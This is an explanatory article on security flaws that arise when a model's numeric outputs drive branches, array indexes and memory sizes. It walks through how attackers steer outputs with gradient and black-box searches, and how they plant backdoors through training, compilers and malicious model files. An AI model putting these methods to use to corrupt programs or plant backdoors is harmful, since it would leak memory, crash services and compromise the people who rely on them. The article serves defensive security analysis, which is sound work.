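# Security vulnerabilities from machine-learning outputs used in control-sensitive code

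## How a model's output comes to control a program

A learned model, such as a linear regression or a large neural network, is a function whose parameters are fitted to data. Programs call it like any other function and get numbers back. Often a program only displays the numbers, and a person can decide whether to trust them. In other programs, the numbers determine which instructions run next or which memory the processor reads and writes, without anyone reviewing them first. Security engineers call the place where a value takes effect in this way a sink, and code that contains one is control-sensitive. If an outsider can influence the model's output and the code uses it unchecked, the outsider may be able to make the program crash, stall, leak data or do the wrong thing.

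### From a score to a memory address

Model outputs take several forms. A spam filter returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. A classifier with 80 classes returns 80 scores, and the program takes the position of the largest (an operation called argmax) to get a class number from 0 to 79. An object detector also returns coordinates for the box around each object it finds. Some databases replace part of their search structure with a model that predicts a record's position. A language model returns a score for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. A selection step reduces those scores to one token number, which the program looks up in a table to get text.

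Programs act on such numbers through branches and through memory. A branch is a point where a condition, such as whether a score exceeds 0.8, determines which path the program takes. Memory is a long row of numbered bytes, and a byte's number is its address. A buffer is a stretch of memory that the program has reserved, an array is a buffer of equal-sized elements, and an index gives an element's place in the array. To reach element *i*, the processor multiplies *i* by the element size and adds the result to the address where the array begins. C and C++ do not require a check that *i* lies inside the array. If a program tries to read element 700 of a plain array with 640 elements, it typically reads whatever lies beyond the end, which is an out-of-bounds access. Java raises an error instead, so the program does not read the neighbouring memory, though the error may still stop the program.

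Sinks for model outputs fall into three kinds: branches, indexes and addresses, and sizes and loop counts. The program below contains all three. It finds an object in an uploaded picture, crops the picture around the object and passes the crop to a suitable handler.

```
image = read_upload()                        # 640 columns, 480 rows
score, class, x, y, w, h = detector(image)   # six model outputs

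if score > 0.8:                              # branch
    crop = allocate(w * h)                   # size
    for row from 0 to h - 1:                 # loop count
        for col from 0 to w - 1:             # loop count
            crop[row * w + col] =
                image[(y + row) * 640 + (x + col)]   # index
    handler = handlers[class]                # index into a table of code addresses
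    handler(crop)                            # jump to that address
```

`x` and `y` are the coordinates of the box's top left corner, and `w` and `h` are its width and height, all in whole pixels. The picture is stored in memory row by row, with one byte per pixel. For an ordinary photograph, the detector might return a box 120 pixels wide and 150 high with its corner at (200, 100), and the program works.

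If the model returns `y` = 470 and `h` = 50, the loop reads rows 470 to 519. The picture ends at row 479, so the last 40 rows of the crop come from memory that belongs to something else. If the handler sends the crop back as a thumbnail, the uploader receives the contents of that memory. If the crop extends past the right edge instead, the program usually produces a scrambled picture and no error, because in this layout column 640 of one row is column 0 of the next.

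If the sizes `w` and `h` are both 50,000, the program requests 2.5 billion bytes and begins 2.5 billion passes through the inner loop, though a bad read may crash it first. Either way, the result is a denial of service, because the system crashes or becomes too slow to use. If both are 65,536, their product is 2³², which wraps to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the program reserves no space for the data it then writes.

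The handler lookup uses the class number as a table index, then jumps to the address stored at that position. If the detector distinguishes 80 classes and the programmer wrote ten handlers, class number 57 makes the program read past the end of the table and jump to whatever address it finds there. The test on `score` is less dangerous in one respect, because the programmer intended both of its paths and every memory access along them may be legal. However, a wrong score can still make the program take the wrong path, which is serious if that path unlocks a door.

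### Why the number stays untrusted

Every box in the detector's training data lay inside its picture, so one might expect the detector to have picked that up. Mostly it will have. But training works on averages. CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out the usual objective, which in standard notation reads

$$\theta_\star = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, L\left(f(\theta, x), y\right)$$

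where $f$ is the model, $\theta$ its parameters, $x$ an input, $y$ the right answer and $L$ the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data. A box that sticks out of the picture by one pixel, once in ten thousand pictures, adds next to nothing to that average, and it is an out-of-bounds read all the same. For pictures unlike the training data the objective contains no term whatever.

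Training makes good outputs likely on familiar data but does not limit what a model outputs on other data, so a value that a program derives from untrusted input remains untrusted after passing through a model. Security tools already treat ordinary functions in much this way, and a learned model is one more function that data can pass through. *CWE-681*, an entry in the catalogue of software weakness types maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, outlines the technique, in which a static analyser examines code without running it, models the flow of data and searches for paths from "sources", where input originates, to "sinks".

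Some functions on the path do restrict a value to a safe range. A function that turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 639 into 639 returns a valid column for any number it receives. Similarly, argmax over 80 scores returns a number from 0 to 79, at least when the scores are proper numbers. The guarantee comes from this fixed last step, not from training. It covers only the range, so an attacker who can make the model produce any class number from 0 to 79 can still choose the handler.

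Some field evidence suggests that the surrounding code matters as much as this argument implies. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that the team developed with full access to deployed systems with millions of users. The flaws they found often lay in how programmed logic combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. In one case, the first model failed to stop an invalid input, so later models worked on data outside their valid range. An adversarial input, one crafted to mislead, then led to a compromise of the full system. Inputs that were merely unfamiliar caused downstream models and code to behave in "undefined ways", which gave attackers information for their next attempt. The team also found code that expected a model's outputs to follow a particular distribution,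 which kept engineers from quickly replacing a vulnerable model.

Evtimov and colleagues do not name any products or count flaws. Their term "undefined" does not refer to undefined behaviour in C, which is an operation for which the language standard prescribes no result. Their account gives good reason to examine the logic around a model, but it does not establish how often a bad output affects memory.

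### Who can influence the number

The most obvious potential attacker is the sender of an input, here the person who uploads the picture. "Sender" is meant broadly, since some attacks don't require access to a file. CERT/CC's examples include spectacle frames that make a face-recognition system report an identity of the attacker's choice, and road stickers that forced a Tesla on Autopilot to change lanes on a closed course in March 2019. With some information about the model or its data, an attacker can search for an input that produces the desired result, which CERT/CC estimated takes from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. The amount of access an attacker needs is not always clear, but more access makes the search easier. Evtimov and colleagues observed that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component, and concluded that a system should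 stop answering a sender after several bad inputs.

Someone who contributes training data can attack earlier, by adding or altering examples so that the fitted model errs in a way that helps them. This is called data poisoning. People whom nobody would think of as developers may be able to poison the data. If a database refits its position-predicting model to its own contents, everyone with permission to insert a record supplies training data.

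The supplier of a model file has the most direct control, because the parameters determine how the model responds to every input. A hostile supplier could train a detector that works correctly except on pictures with a certain mark, for which it returns `y` = 470 and `h` = 50. An honest supplier can also do damage by shipping a new version with 200 classes to a programmer whose table holds 80 handlers.

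Servers often process requests from many users together and keep their data in shared buffers. If one user's input affects the number that determines where data goes in such a buffer, that input can harm another user who sent nothing unusual.

### Library bugs and executed text

Bugs in the machine-learning library itself are a separate problem that is easy to confuse with this one. The library has code for decoding pictures and loading model files, and a malformed file can overrun a buffer in that code before the model returns any output. Fixing the library removes such a bug. The cropping program will still leak memory even if the library is flawless, because the faulty line is in the program's own code.

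The second problem is text that a language model produces and a program then executes. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on application security, gives the standard cases, in which model text goes straight into a system shell, a browser runs it as a script, or a database runs it as a query. These cases are dangerous because an interpreter treats part of the text as instructions. The usual remedies keep instructions and data apart by escaping special characters or by sending a query and its values separately. Escaping doesn't help when the output is a number. 470 is a valid integer, and a program can detect that 470 plus 50 is too large only by comparing the sum with the height of the picture.

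OWASP's first piece of advice, "Treat the model as any other user", applies equally to numbers. The two problems also overlap slightly. OWASP's examples include file paths that a program assembles from model text, which work much like addresses, and a chatbot whose unchecked reply causes an extension to shut down for maintenance, which is close to a steered branch.

### How public catalogues classify it

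Security teams record flaws in two linked catalogues. CVE lists vulnerabilities in specific products. MITRE's CWE lists general types of weakness, and a CVE record can include a CWE number to identify the type of weakness behind the vulnerability. Several CWE entries relate to the weakness in the cropping program.

MITRE's *CWE-1039*, from 2018, covers products that use an automated mechanism such as machine learning to recognise complex inputs like images or audio, but do not properly handle inputs that an attacker has altered or constructed so that the mechanism detects the wrong concept. The entry fits the case of an uploader who causes a picture to be misclassified. It is a poor fit for a bounding box that falls outside the picture, because a bad coordinate is not a wrong concept, and for accidental bad outputs, because no attacker altered the input. MITRE notes that disruption of the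 recognition system could cause "further downstream failures of the software" but does not elaborate. Analysts may apply the label only after careful review, because the entry is abstract and has no more specific entries beneath it.

MITRE's *CWE-1426* comes closer to describing the missing check. It applies when a product invokes a generative AI component and does not sufficiently validate the outputs against its "intended security, content, or privacy policy". However, an object detector is not generative in that sense, and "policy" is not a natural term for the bounds of an array. MITRE also discourages using this entry to label real vulnerabilities, because it may change substantially and people often misinterpret it. MITRE notes that many reports of prompt injection appear to be ordinary injection in which the input comes from a model instead of directly from the adversary. It compares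 this to second-order SQL injection, in which hostile text is stored in a database and takes effect when a later query uses it. An adversary's input can also reach a program indirectly through the numbers a model outputs.

The older entries describe the sink. MITRE's *CWE-129* covers untrusted input that a product uses to calculate an array index without proper validation. According to MITRE, one common cause is using a function's return value directly, as `handlers[class]` does. An invalid index can crash the program or cause it to read or change memory it should not, and an attacker who can control the index precisely may be able to run their own code. In one of MITRE's examples, the code checks only the upper limit, so negative numbers get through. The weakness can also lead to CWE-789, allocation of an excessive amount of memory. CWE-681 covers conversion between numeric types, which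 is a hidden step in the cropping program because detectors commonly return fractional values and an index has to be a whole number. MITRE warns of a vulnerability if the program uses the converted number to allocate resources or make a security decision.

In March 2020, CERT/CC instead treated misclassification as "a vulnerability in the algorithm" in its note VU#425163. The algorithm is gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of parameters by which engineers train neural networks. The note identifies no vendor, and the fields used to calculate its severity score are blank. CERT/CC claims that for any input $x$ with label $y$, one can find another input $x'$, less than an arbitrary distance $\epsilon$ from $x$, with an arbitrarily different label. If this is meant to hold for every $\epsilon$, it is too strong. An ordinary network's scores vary continuously with its input, so wherever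 one class is strictly ahead, a small enough change does not change the label. An attacker needs only the weaker claim that a small change is often enough to change it. The note covers only misclassification, and CERT/CC treats the consequences as dependent on the system around the model.

No single CWE entry fits because the weakness is a sequence of steps. An altered image produces a bad coordinate, the program fails to check it, a conversion may change it further, and the program then uses it as an index or a size. MITRE calls such a sequence a chain, and each of the entries covers one link. If the output only selects a valid but wrong branch, the memory-related links are absent and CWE-129 does not apply.

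MITRE's guide to AI products does not connect the steps by which a model's output comes to control a program. The guide, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, first appeared in CWE version 4.20 (April 2026) and lists 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in the catalogue. Most of those not specific to AI concern commands, scripts, file paths and permissions. The guide omits CWE-129 (improper validation of an array index), CWE-681 (incorrect conversion between numeric types) and all other entries about the bounds of memory. MITRE acknowledges there that common attacks on AI remain difficult to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0 on 28 October, with 16 new weaknesses. MITRE's list of changes shows that CWE-129 and CWE-681 remain in the catalogue, with changed links to other entries.

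Real cases are hard to count. In July 2026, the public vulnerability database GCVE listed three CVE records under CWE-1426 on its page *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*: a security feature bypass in Visual Studio Code with GitHub Copilot, and two flaws in the messaging product Mattermost. None describes a numerical output used as an index or a size. The records under CWE-1039, on GCVE's page *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*, include a spoofing flaw in Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric sign-in, which fits the category. They also include a flaw in the FTP module of Snort, a network traffic inspection engine used in Cisco products, but that record mentions no learned model. A crash caused by a bad coordinate would probably be filed under CWE-129 or a general out-of-bounds label, perhaps with no mention of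 a model, so a search by AI label could easily miss it.

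## How an attacker steers a model's output

To make the cropping program leak memory, an attacker has to get the detector to return a box that hangs over the bottom edge of the picture. The work has four steps:

1. Find a sink that uses a model output without checking it.
2. Work out the set $T$ of output values that make the sink fail.
3. Find an input $x + \delta$ for which $f(x + \delta)$ lies in $T$, where $x$ is an ordinary input and the change $\delta$ stays within allowed limits.
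4. Deliver that input through the real preprocessing, meaning the decoding, resizing and rescaling that happen before the program calls the model.

The first two steps are ordinary security work on the surrounding code. The difficulty of the third depends largely on the size of $T$. For a picture with 480 rows, $T$ contains every output with $y + h$ above 480, so the attacker doesn't need any particular value. Sending the handler lookup to one chosen entry is harder in this respect, because only one class number works.

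The change $\delta$ has to be slight if a person will look at the picture. Otherwise, the attacker can send anything the file format permits. Research on such altered inputs, known as adversarial examples, mostly assumes slight changes, so an unsupervised upload form allows larger changes than most of this research considers.

### The linear case

The third step has an exact answer for a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is a list of $n$ weights and $b$ is a constant. If no input may change by more than $\epsilon$, the output changes by

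$$w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i \;\le\; \sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The attacker reaches this maximum by raising every input with a positive weight and lowering every input with a negative weight, each by $\epsilon$. Reversing these changes produces an equal shift downwards. If the mean absolute weight is $m$, the shift equals $\epsilon m n$, so it grows with the number of inputs $n$ even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to show that even a simple model can be easy to fool.

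A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and $\epsilon$ = 0.03, the largest shift is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, each pixel changes by less than eight grey levels.

Random noise of the same strength does far less because most of its effects cancel out. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.03 at random, the model's output typically shifts by 0.03, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A model can therefore pass many tests with noisy pictures and still be easy to steer. Two networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on noisy pictures still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples.

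Whether a shift of 3 matters depends on what the output measures. If a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts the output to a score, a shift from −1.5 to 1.5 raises the score from 0.18 to 0.82, enough to pass the program's test for a score above 0.8. If the output is a coordinate, a shift of 3 pixels matters only for a box that was already at the edge, but when the unit is picture heights, the same shift moves the box by three times the height of the picture.

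Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with $\epsilon$ = 0.25. That is a large change per pixel, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people could still read them.

### Gradient search

A neural network has no single list of weights from input to output. At any given input, however, it has a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. Training software already computes gradients with respect to the parameters by a procedure called backpropagation, and the same procedure gives them with respect to the input. Goodfellow and colleagues put the gradient in the place of the weights:

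$$\delta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss function used in training, $\theta$ the parameters and $y$ the right answer. This "fast gradient sign method" takes one step and is only an approximation for a neural network, but it made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues also show a case in which a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image altered a large photograph classifier's label.

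That formula pushes the output away from the right answer, in whatever direction is quickest. To steer the output into $T$, the attacker replaces the training cost with a measure of how far the output is from $T$. For the memory leak, a suitable measure is

$$g = \max(0,\; 481 - (y + h))$$

where $y$ and $h$ are now the detector's coordinates before rounding. The attacker moves every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers $g$, returns any pixel that has gone beyond its limit to the limit, and repeats until $g$ reaches zero. This is projected gradient descent. It can fail, since a search that only goes downhill may get stuck, and attackers usually restart it from several points.

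The method works on numerical ranges as well as class labels. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) applies it to networks that compute on encrypted data, where intermediate values have to stay inside an expected range. The search is for ordinary-looking inputs that push a value out of that range. Such overflows also occurred without an attacker, when a network trained on one collection of handwritten digits received digits from another.

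### Attacks without the weights

Computing a gradient requires the weights, and an attack that uses them is called white-box. An attacker who can only send inputs and see outputs may still estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time. For the linear model above, the attacker can recover all the weights and the constant exactly with 10,001 queries, if the service returns full-precision scores. For a neural network, the same number of queries gives an estimate at only one point, and the attacker needs a new estimate after each step. Other estimation methods need fewer queries, but the total can still be large. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, mention millions of queries for attacks of this kind.

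*Hacking Neural Networks* (Kissner, 2019) describes a cruder version. To get past an iris scanner, the attacker starts with a picture of another person's iris, preferably of the right colour, and keeps adding small random changes until the scanner accepts the picture. Like Evtimov and colleagues, Kissner recommends limiting the number of attempts. With a memory fault, the attacker may not need to see the model's output, because a crash or a thumbnail with a corrupted strip at the bottom shows that it reached $T$.

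The attacker's other option is to train or download a similar model, run the white-box search on that substitute, and send the result to the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one they had trained to resist attack. Examples made for the ordinary network fooled the resistant one 19.6% of the time, about as often as examples made for the resistant one directly (17.9%). Examples made for the resistant network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time.

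These rates count any wrong class as a success. Requiring a coordinate to fall in a particular range is a stricter test, and there is no reason to expect the same rates. Transfer seems plausible if $T$ is as large as "any box that crosses the bottom edge", but an attacker would probably need feedback from the real system if $T$ is a single row number.

### What the last layer allows

However good the search is, it can only reach values that the model's last step is able to return.

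| Last step | Values it can return | What an attacker can aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax over *k* scores | Whole numbers from 0 to *k* − 1 | Any existing class, including one the program has no handler for |
| Sigmoid | 0 to 1 | Either side of a threshold |
| Linear | No useful bound | Coordinates, positions and sizes far outside the valid range |
| Exponential | Above 0, with no useful upper bound | Very large sizes from moderate shifts |

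If every pixel lies between 0 and 1, the outputs of the linear model above can span a range of at most 100, the sum of its absolute weights. That bound is of little use if the valid output range is 0 to 1, and in a deep network the corresponding bound usually grows with each layer. If the program does not check its inputs, the output has no bound. Kissner points out that a very large input may send the output towards infinity.

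The exponential row applies to many object detectors, which calculate a box's width and height as the exponentials of raw outputs. Adding 3 to both raw outputs multiplies the width and height by $e^3$, or about 20, so the box of 120 by 150 pixels becomes roughly 2,400 by 3,000, several times larger than the picture.

The sigmoid row holds for ordinary numbers, but rounding matters at the ends of the range. A sigmoid's exact value is always below 1, but 32-bit arithmetic can round it to 1. This rounding is one way a network can produce a value that is not an ordinary number.

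### Infinities and NaN

The largest finite 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a larger result becomes infinity. Infinity minus infinity and zero divided by zero are undefined, so the processor returns NaN ("not a number"). Almost any further arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, so a single one inside a network can spread to the output. It can cause further problems when a program converts it to a whole number for use as an index.

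Sometimes an attacker does not need to search for a suitable input. *Exposing Numerical Bugs in Deep Learning via Gradient Back-Propagation* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that prepares video frames by subtracting the mean of their values and dividing by the standard deviation. If all the values are equal, as in a blank frame, the program divides zero by zero. Developers discovered the bug only after the program's release. A service that accepts lists of floating-point numbers instead of picture files may be even easier to attack, since the sender may be able to include a NaN.

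Other cases depend on a value inside the network. Division fails if the divisor is zero, a logarithm requires a positive number, and an exponential overflows if its argument is too large. Software engineering researchers have built tools to help developers find inputs that push a value into one of these invalid ranges. The same tools carry out the third step of an attack, with $T$ equal to the set of numerical failures.

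One approach is to calculate the ranges of variables without running the program. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures*, did this with a tool called DEBAR. In their example, TensorFlow's object-detection code builds rectangles from a centre between −1 and 1 and an offset between 0 and 2, then divides by the area. Tracking each variable's range separately gives an area between −12 and 36, even though an area can't be negative. DEBAR also tracks how variables are related, so it accounts for the centre cancelling out when one edge is subtracted from the other. Each side is therefore twice the offset, and the area is between 0 and 16. That range still includes 0, and the division by zero is a real bug. On 48 real network designs, DEBAR gave 529 warnings, of which 299 were correct.

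Yan and colleagues took the other approach with GRIST, a tool that runs the program and searches for inputs that make it fail. GRIST finds operations that could fail and defines a loss for each, a number that falls as the operation's input approaches the invalid range. It then follows the gradient back to the program's inputs and changes them to lower the loss, much as an attacker would. On 63 real programs, GRIST exposed 78 bugs, 56 previously unknown, and missed one known bug. DEBAR missed 31 bugs in the same programs and raised 12 false alarms.

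One of the bugs occurred even though the programmer had tried to prevent it by adding 10⁻¹⁰ inside a logarithm of $1 - p$, where $p$ came from a sigmoid, to keep the logarithm's argument above zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gap between 1 and the next larger number is about 10⁻⁷, so adding 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 changes nothing. Yan and colleagues report that a $p$ that should have been 1 came out slightly larger, which made the argument negative and the result NaN.

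*Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents RANUM, a tool that combines both approaches. It first calculates ranges, then starts its search from many random points. RANUM detected all 79 known defects in GRIST's collection of programs, while DEBAR detected 48, and it triggered all 79 in each of ten runs. The paper's worked example is a two-class model with weights of 5 and −5. The input (10, −10) gives the classes raw scores of 100.9 and −100.9. Softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, should assign about 10⁻⁸⁸ to the second class. No positive 32-bit number is that small, so the result is 0, and the program then takes the logarithm of 0.

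These success rates are less alarming than they look, because RANUM and GRIST choose the weights as well as the input. Someone who uploads a picture doesn't get to choose the weights. Li and colleagues recognised the problem from the developer's side, since training might never produce the chosen weights, and they added a search for a training example that does. A single training step changes the starting weights $w_0$ to

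$$w = w_0 - \gamma \nabla_w L(x_{\text{train}}; w_0)$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size and $L$ the training loss. Given the weights that will fail, one can solve for the gradient that leads to them, and then search for an example that has this gradient. RANUM succeeded in 733 of 790 runs. This is a small instance of data poisoning, though an artificial one, because the guarantee applies only if the training set consists of that one example or copies of it. Random guessing succeeded in 649 runs, which suggests that many of the defects in the collection are easy to trigger once the weights are free.

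Li and colleagues also found the original repositories for 53 of the defects and judged that 13 needed no repair. In some of those projects the weights or test inputs were fixed, so the failure could not occur and an attacker could not exploit the defect.

*Beyond NaN* (2022) comes closer to a real attack. The attacker knows the network's weights but can change only its input. The network ends in a solver for an optimisation problem, and the earlier layers supply the solver's numbers. The attacker looks for an input that makes the solver's calculation break down and return NaN, causing a denial of service. The altered input can be close to a valid one, but the attack doesn't require this.

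The most recent of the tools can detect failures that don't show up as NaN or infinity. Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions*, trained a small classifier for each of 25 risky functions. The classifier predicts whether raising or lowering the values about to enter the function will lead to a failure. The tool then uses the gradient to turn that prediction into a change to the program's input. It found all 79 defects in GRIST's collection. In 15 programs from GitHub, it found 13 bugs, one of which the developers had confirmed, while GRIST and RANUM found three each.

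In one case, a PyTorch function that measures the similarity of two vectors returned 0.84 instead of 0.91, because PyTorch replaces very small vector lengths with 10⁻⁸. In another, a tumour-detection model gave brain scans with a visible tumour scores just under 0.5, which meant "no tumour". The repair was to start training from different weights, after which one of these scans scored 0.97. Sharmin and colleagues classify the fault as a numerical bug, but given this repair, it could equally be called poor training. A check for NaN would miss both errors, because the wrong outputs were ordinary numbers.

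### Altered weights and incubated exploits

An attacker who can change the weights needs to search much less. The usual method is a backdoor, as in the hostile supplier's detector that fails only on pictures with a certain mark (the trigger). The simplest way to make one, which Kissner describes, is to continue training the finished model on the trigger image, with the desired answer as its label. Small training steps keep the rest of the model's behaviour intact. The owner's test set will almost certainly not contain the trigger, so accuracy looks unchanged. For a detector, the desired answer can be an exact box, and the attacker can keep trying until the output rounds to the right row.

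A backdoor may also be absent from the file that a reviewer examines. Chen and colleagues exploited deep-learning compilers, the programs that turn a model into faster code for a particular chip. Compilers reorder additions, and in floating-point arithmetic $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. In ordinary models, they measured differences of about a millionth or less. Their attack prepares a model in which one layer magnifies these differences. The trigger had no effect before compilation, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. Once the model was compiled, the trigger worked every time, on six models and three unmodified compilers.

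They also looked at 100 of the most popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Nobody had planted anything in these models, but in 31 of them the researchers found inputs whose class changed on compilation. This result is easier to explain, because they searched for inputs whose two highest scores were almost equal, and a tiny difference can change which score is higher.

An attacker with physical access can alter weights in a cruder way. In *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a single electromagnetic pulse aimed at a chip turned between 1.17% and 1.30% of the 32-bit weights in each affected block into NaN. With 16-bit weights, the share was about a tenth of that. 8-bit integer weights cannot be NaN, and a fault cannot push them beyond a fixed maximum. This method can break the model but gives the attacker little control over the value it outputs.

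An attacker can often use an ordinary software bug to get the altered weights onto someone else's server. In *Incubated Machine Learning Exploits*, a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, Hussain (2024) described work at the security firm Trail of Bits on using bugs in the handling of model files to plant backdoors. The outline for an earlier presentation, BSides Las Vegas' *Incubated Machine Learning Exploits* (2024), defines a hybrid exploit as one that combines any system security problem with a weakness of the model. It defines an incubated exploit as the narrower case in which a bug in input handling leads to a backdoor.

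Pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, lets a file contain instructions that run when a program loads it, and those instructions can alter the model in memory. An audit of safetensors, a library that stores weights in a safer format, found that two programs could read the same file differently, so a reviewer could approve one model while the server loads another. Converting YOLOv7, a widely used object detector, to another format could also change how it behaves.

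An attacker who can run code through a pickle file can already do more than they likely could by steering the model's numeric output. A backdoor in the model is still useful to them because it remains in the saved model after the owner has fixed the loading bug and cleaned the server.

### What limits the attacker

Precision is probably the most serious obstacle for an attacker who controls only the input. Any sufficiently bad box crashes the cropping program, but reading a particular secret requires getting both the row and the column right at once. RANUM had a similar problem with two defects that cause a failure only when a divisor is very close to zero. In ten attempts on each, it found no training example that led to a failure. Some large indexes are also unreachable because a 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent every whole number above 16,777,216.

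The last digits of a model's output also depend on the software that runs it. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) started from inputs that almost produced a wrong answer, and in 18 cases rounding in a particular implementation was enough to make the answer wrong. Differences between frameworks can be more serious. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (2025) counts 175 bugs that produced NaN or inconsistent results, and lists differences between frameworks as one of the main causes. An attacker who needs an exact value has to test the attack on the same software the target runs, and possibly on the same hardware.

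Preprocessing removes some of the attacker's changes. In the linear example, a change of 0.03 corresponds to 7.65 grey levels. An 8-bit picture stores only whole levels, so the attacker is limited to 7, and the shift drops from 3 to about 2.7. Resizing and lossy compression can disrupt a finely tuned pattern more. Attackers who know the preprocessing can include it in the search by looking for an input with $f(p(x+\delta))$ in $T$, where $p$ is the preprocessing. Some systems also check whether the picture shows the expected kind of subject. According to Kissner, an image generated from scratch tends to look like noise and would fail such a check, which is a reason to start from a real photograph.

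Keeping a model's weights secret slows an attacker down, who must either query the model many times or develop the attack on a substitute model and risk that it may not work on the real one. But the weights are often public. The most popular model that Chen and colleagues examined had been downloaded over 220 million times, and anyone attacking a product built on it can download it too. Even if the company behind the product has trained the model further on its own data, the public version is still a good substitute.

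To run code through a steered number, an attacker would have to overcome most of these obstacles at once. In the cropping program, the attacker would need a class number beyond the end of the handler table, and the memory at that spot would have to hold the address of something useful to run. Getting the class number is easier, because argmax returns whole numbers and the attacker can aim for one of them. The published work does not demonstrate a steered numerical output that runs an attacker's code. DEBAR, GRIST, RANUM and the tool by Sharmin and colleagues look for numerical failures or wrong results, and the attack in *Beyond NaN* causes a denial of service. Hussain's exploits work in the opposite direction, using a software bug to corrupt a model.

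## Outputs used as array indexes

A program must convert a fractional coordinate to a whole number before using it as an array index. Unusual model outputs can cause problems both during and after that conversion.

### From output to address

Suppose the detector in the cropping program gives positions as fractions of the picture, with 0 for the first row or column and 1 for the last. The program stores 480 rows of 640 pixels, uses four bytes for each pixel and starts the array at address 10,000,000. If the model returns `y` = 0.5 and `x` = 0.25, the program finds the pixel as follows:

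1. It scales the outputs to the size of the picture: 0.5 × 479 = 239.5 and 0.25 × 639 = 159.75.
2. It rounds them down to 239 and 159.
3. It converts both from floating-point format to integer format.
4. It combines them into one index: 239 × 640 + 159 = 153,119.
5. It multiplies the index by the element size: 153,119 × 4 = 612,476 bytes.
6. It adds the address where the array begins and reads the pixel at 10,612,476.

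If the model returns `y` = 1.02 instead, the same steps give row 488, nine rows below the last one, and the program reads more than 20,000 bytes past the end of the array.

An output of 1.02 converts correctly, so the program can still catch the mistake by comparing 488 with 479. Very large outputs and NaN fail earlier, at step 3.

### What conversion does to bad values

A signed 32-bit integer can hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The ordinary floating-point value 3 × 10⁹ lies outside that range, and NaN has no integer counterpart. The result of converting either one to a 32-bit integer depends on the language and the processor.

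| Rules that apply | 3 × 10⁹ becomes | NaN becomes |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++ standards | Undefined behaviour | Undefined behaviour |
| x86, usual conversion instruction | −2,147,483,648 | −2,147,483,648 |
| 64-bit Arm, usual conversion instruction | 2,147,483,647 | 0 |
| Rust (`as`) and Java (cast) | 2,147,483,647 | 0 |

An x86 processor, the type in most servers, returns one fixed integer for every floating-point value it cannot convert. Arm processors return the nearest integer that fits, or zero for NaN. Rust and Java require the Arm results on every processor. C and C++ leave the result undefined, so a compiled program usually gets whatever the processor returns. A compiler may also assume that such a conversion never happens and optimise the surrounding code accordingly.

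On x86, a converted NaN tends to cause a crash. It becomes the index −2,147,483,648, which in an array of four-byte elements refers to memory 8 gibibytes before the start. The program almost certainly has no memory there, so the operating system stops it with a segmentation fault. On Arm, the same NaN becomes index 0, and the program continues with the wrong element. A developer who tests on an Arm laptop may see an odd-looking crop and no error, then deploy the program to an x86 server where the same input crashes it.

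Even on x86, the outcome can depend on the surrounding arithmetic. If the program multiplies a row number of −2,147,483,648 by 640 in 32-bit integers, the product usually wraps around to zero, which is a valid position. In 64-bit integers, the product remains a large negative number.

These differences affect checks made after the conversion. Testing that the integer is at least 0 and below 640 will usually stop both bad values on x86. On Arm, and in Rust and Java, the same test stops the converted 3 × 10⁹ but not the converted NaN, because NaN becomes 0, which is a valid index. If the programmer tests only the upper limit, the large negative integer produced on x86 also passes. In C and C++, any test after the conversion is too late to prevent undefined behaviour. Checking the floating-point value before the conversion is safer, but then how the check is written matters.

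### A range check that NaN passes

Here are two ways to check that a floating-point value `x` is a valid position in an array of `n` elements:

```
# Version A: lets NaN through
if x < 0 or x >= n:
    reject()
else:
    use(x)

# Version B: stops NaN
if x >= 0 and x < n:
    use(x)
else:
    reject()
```

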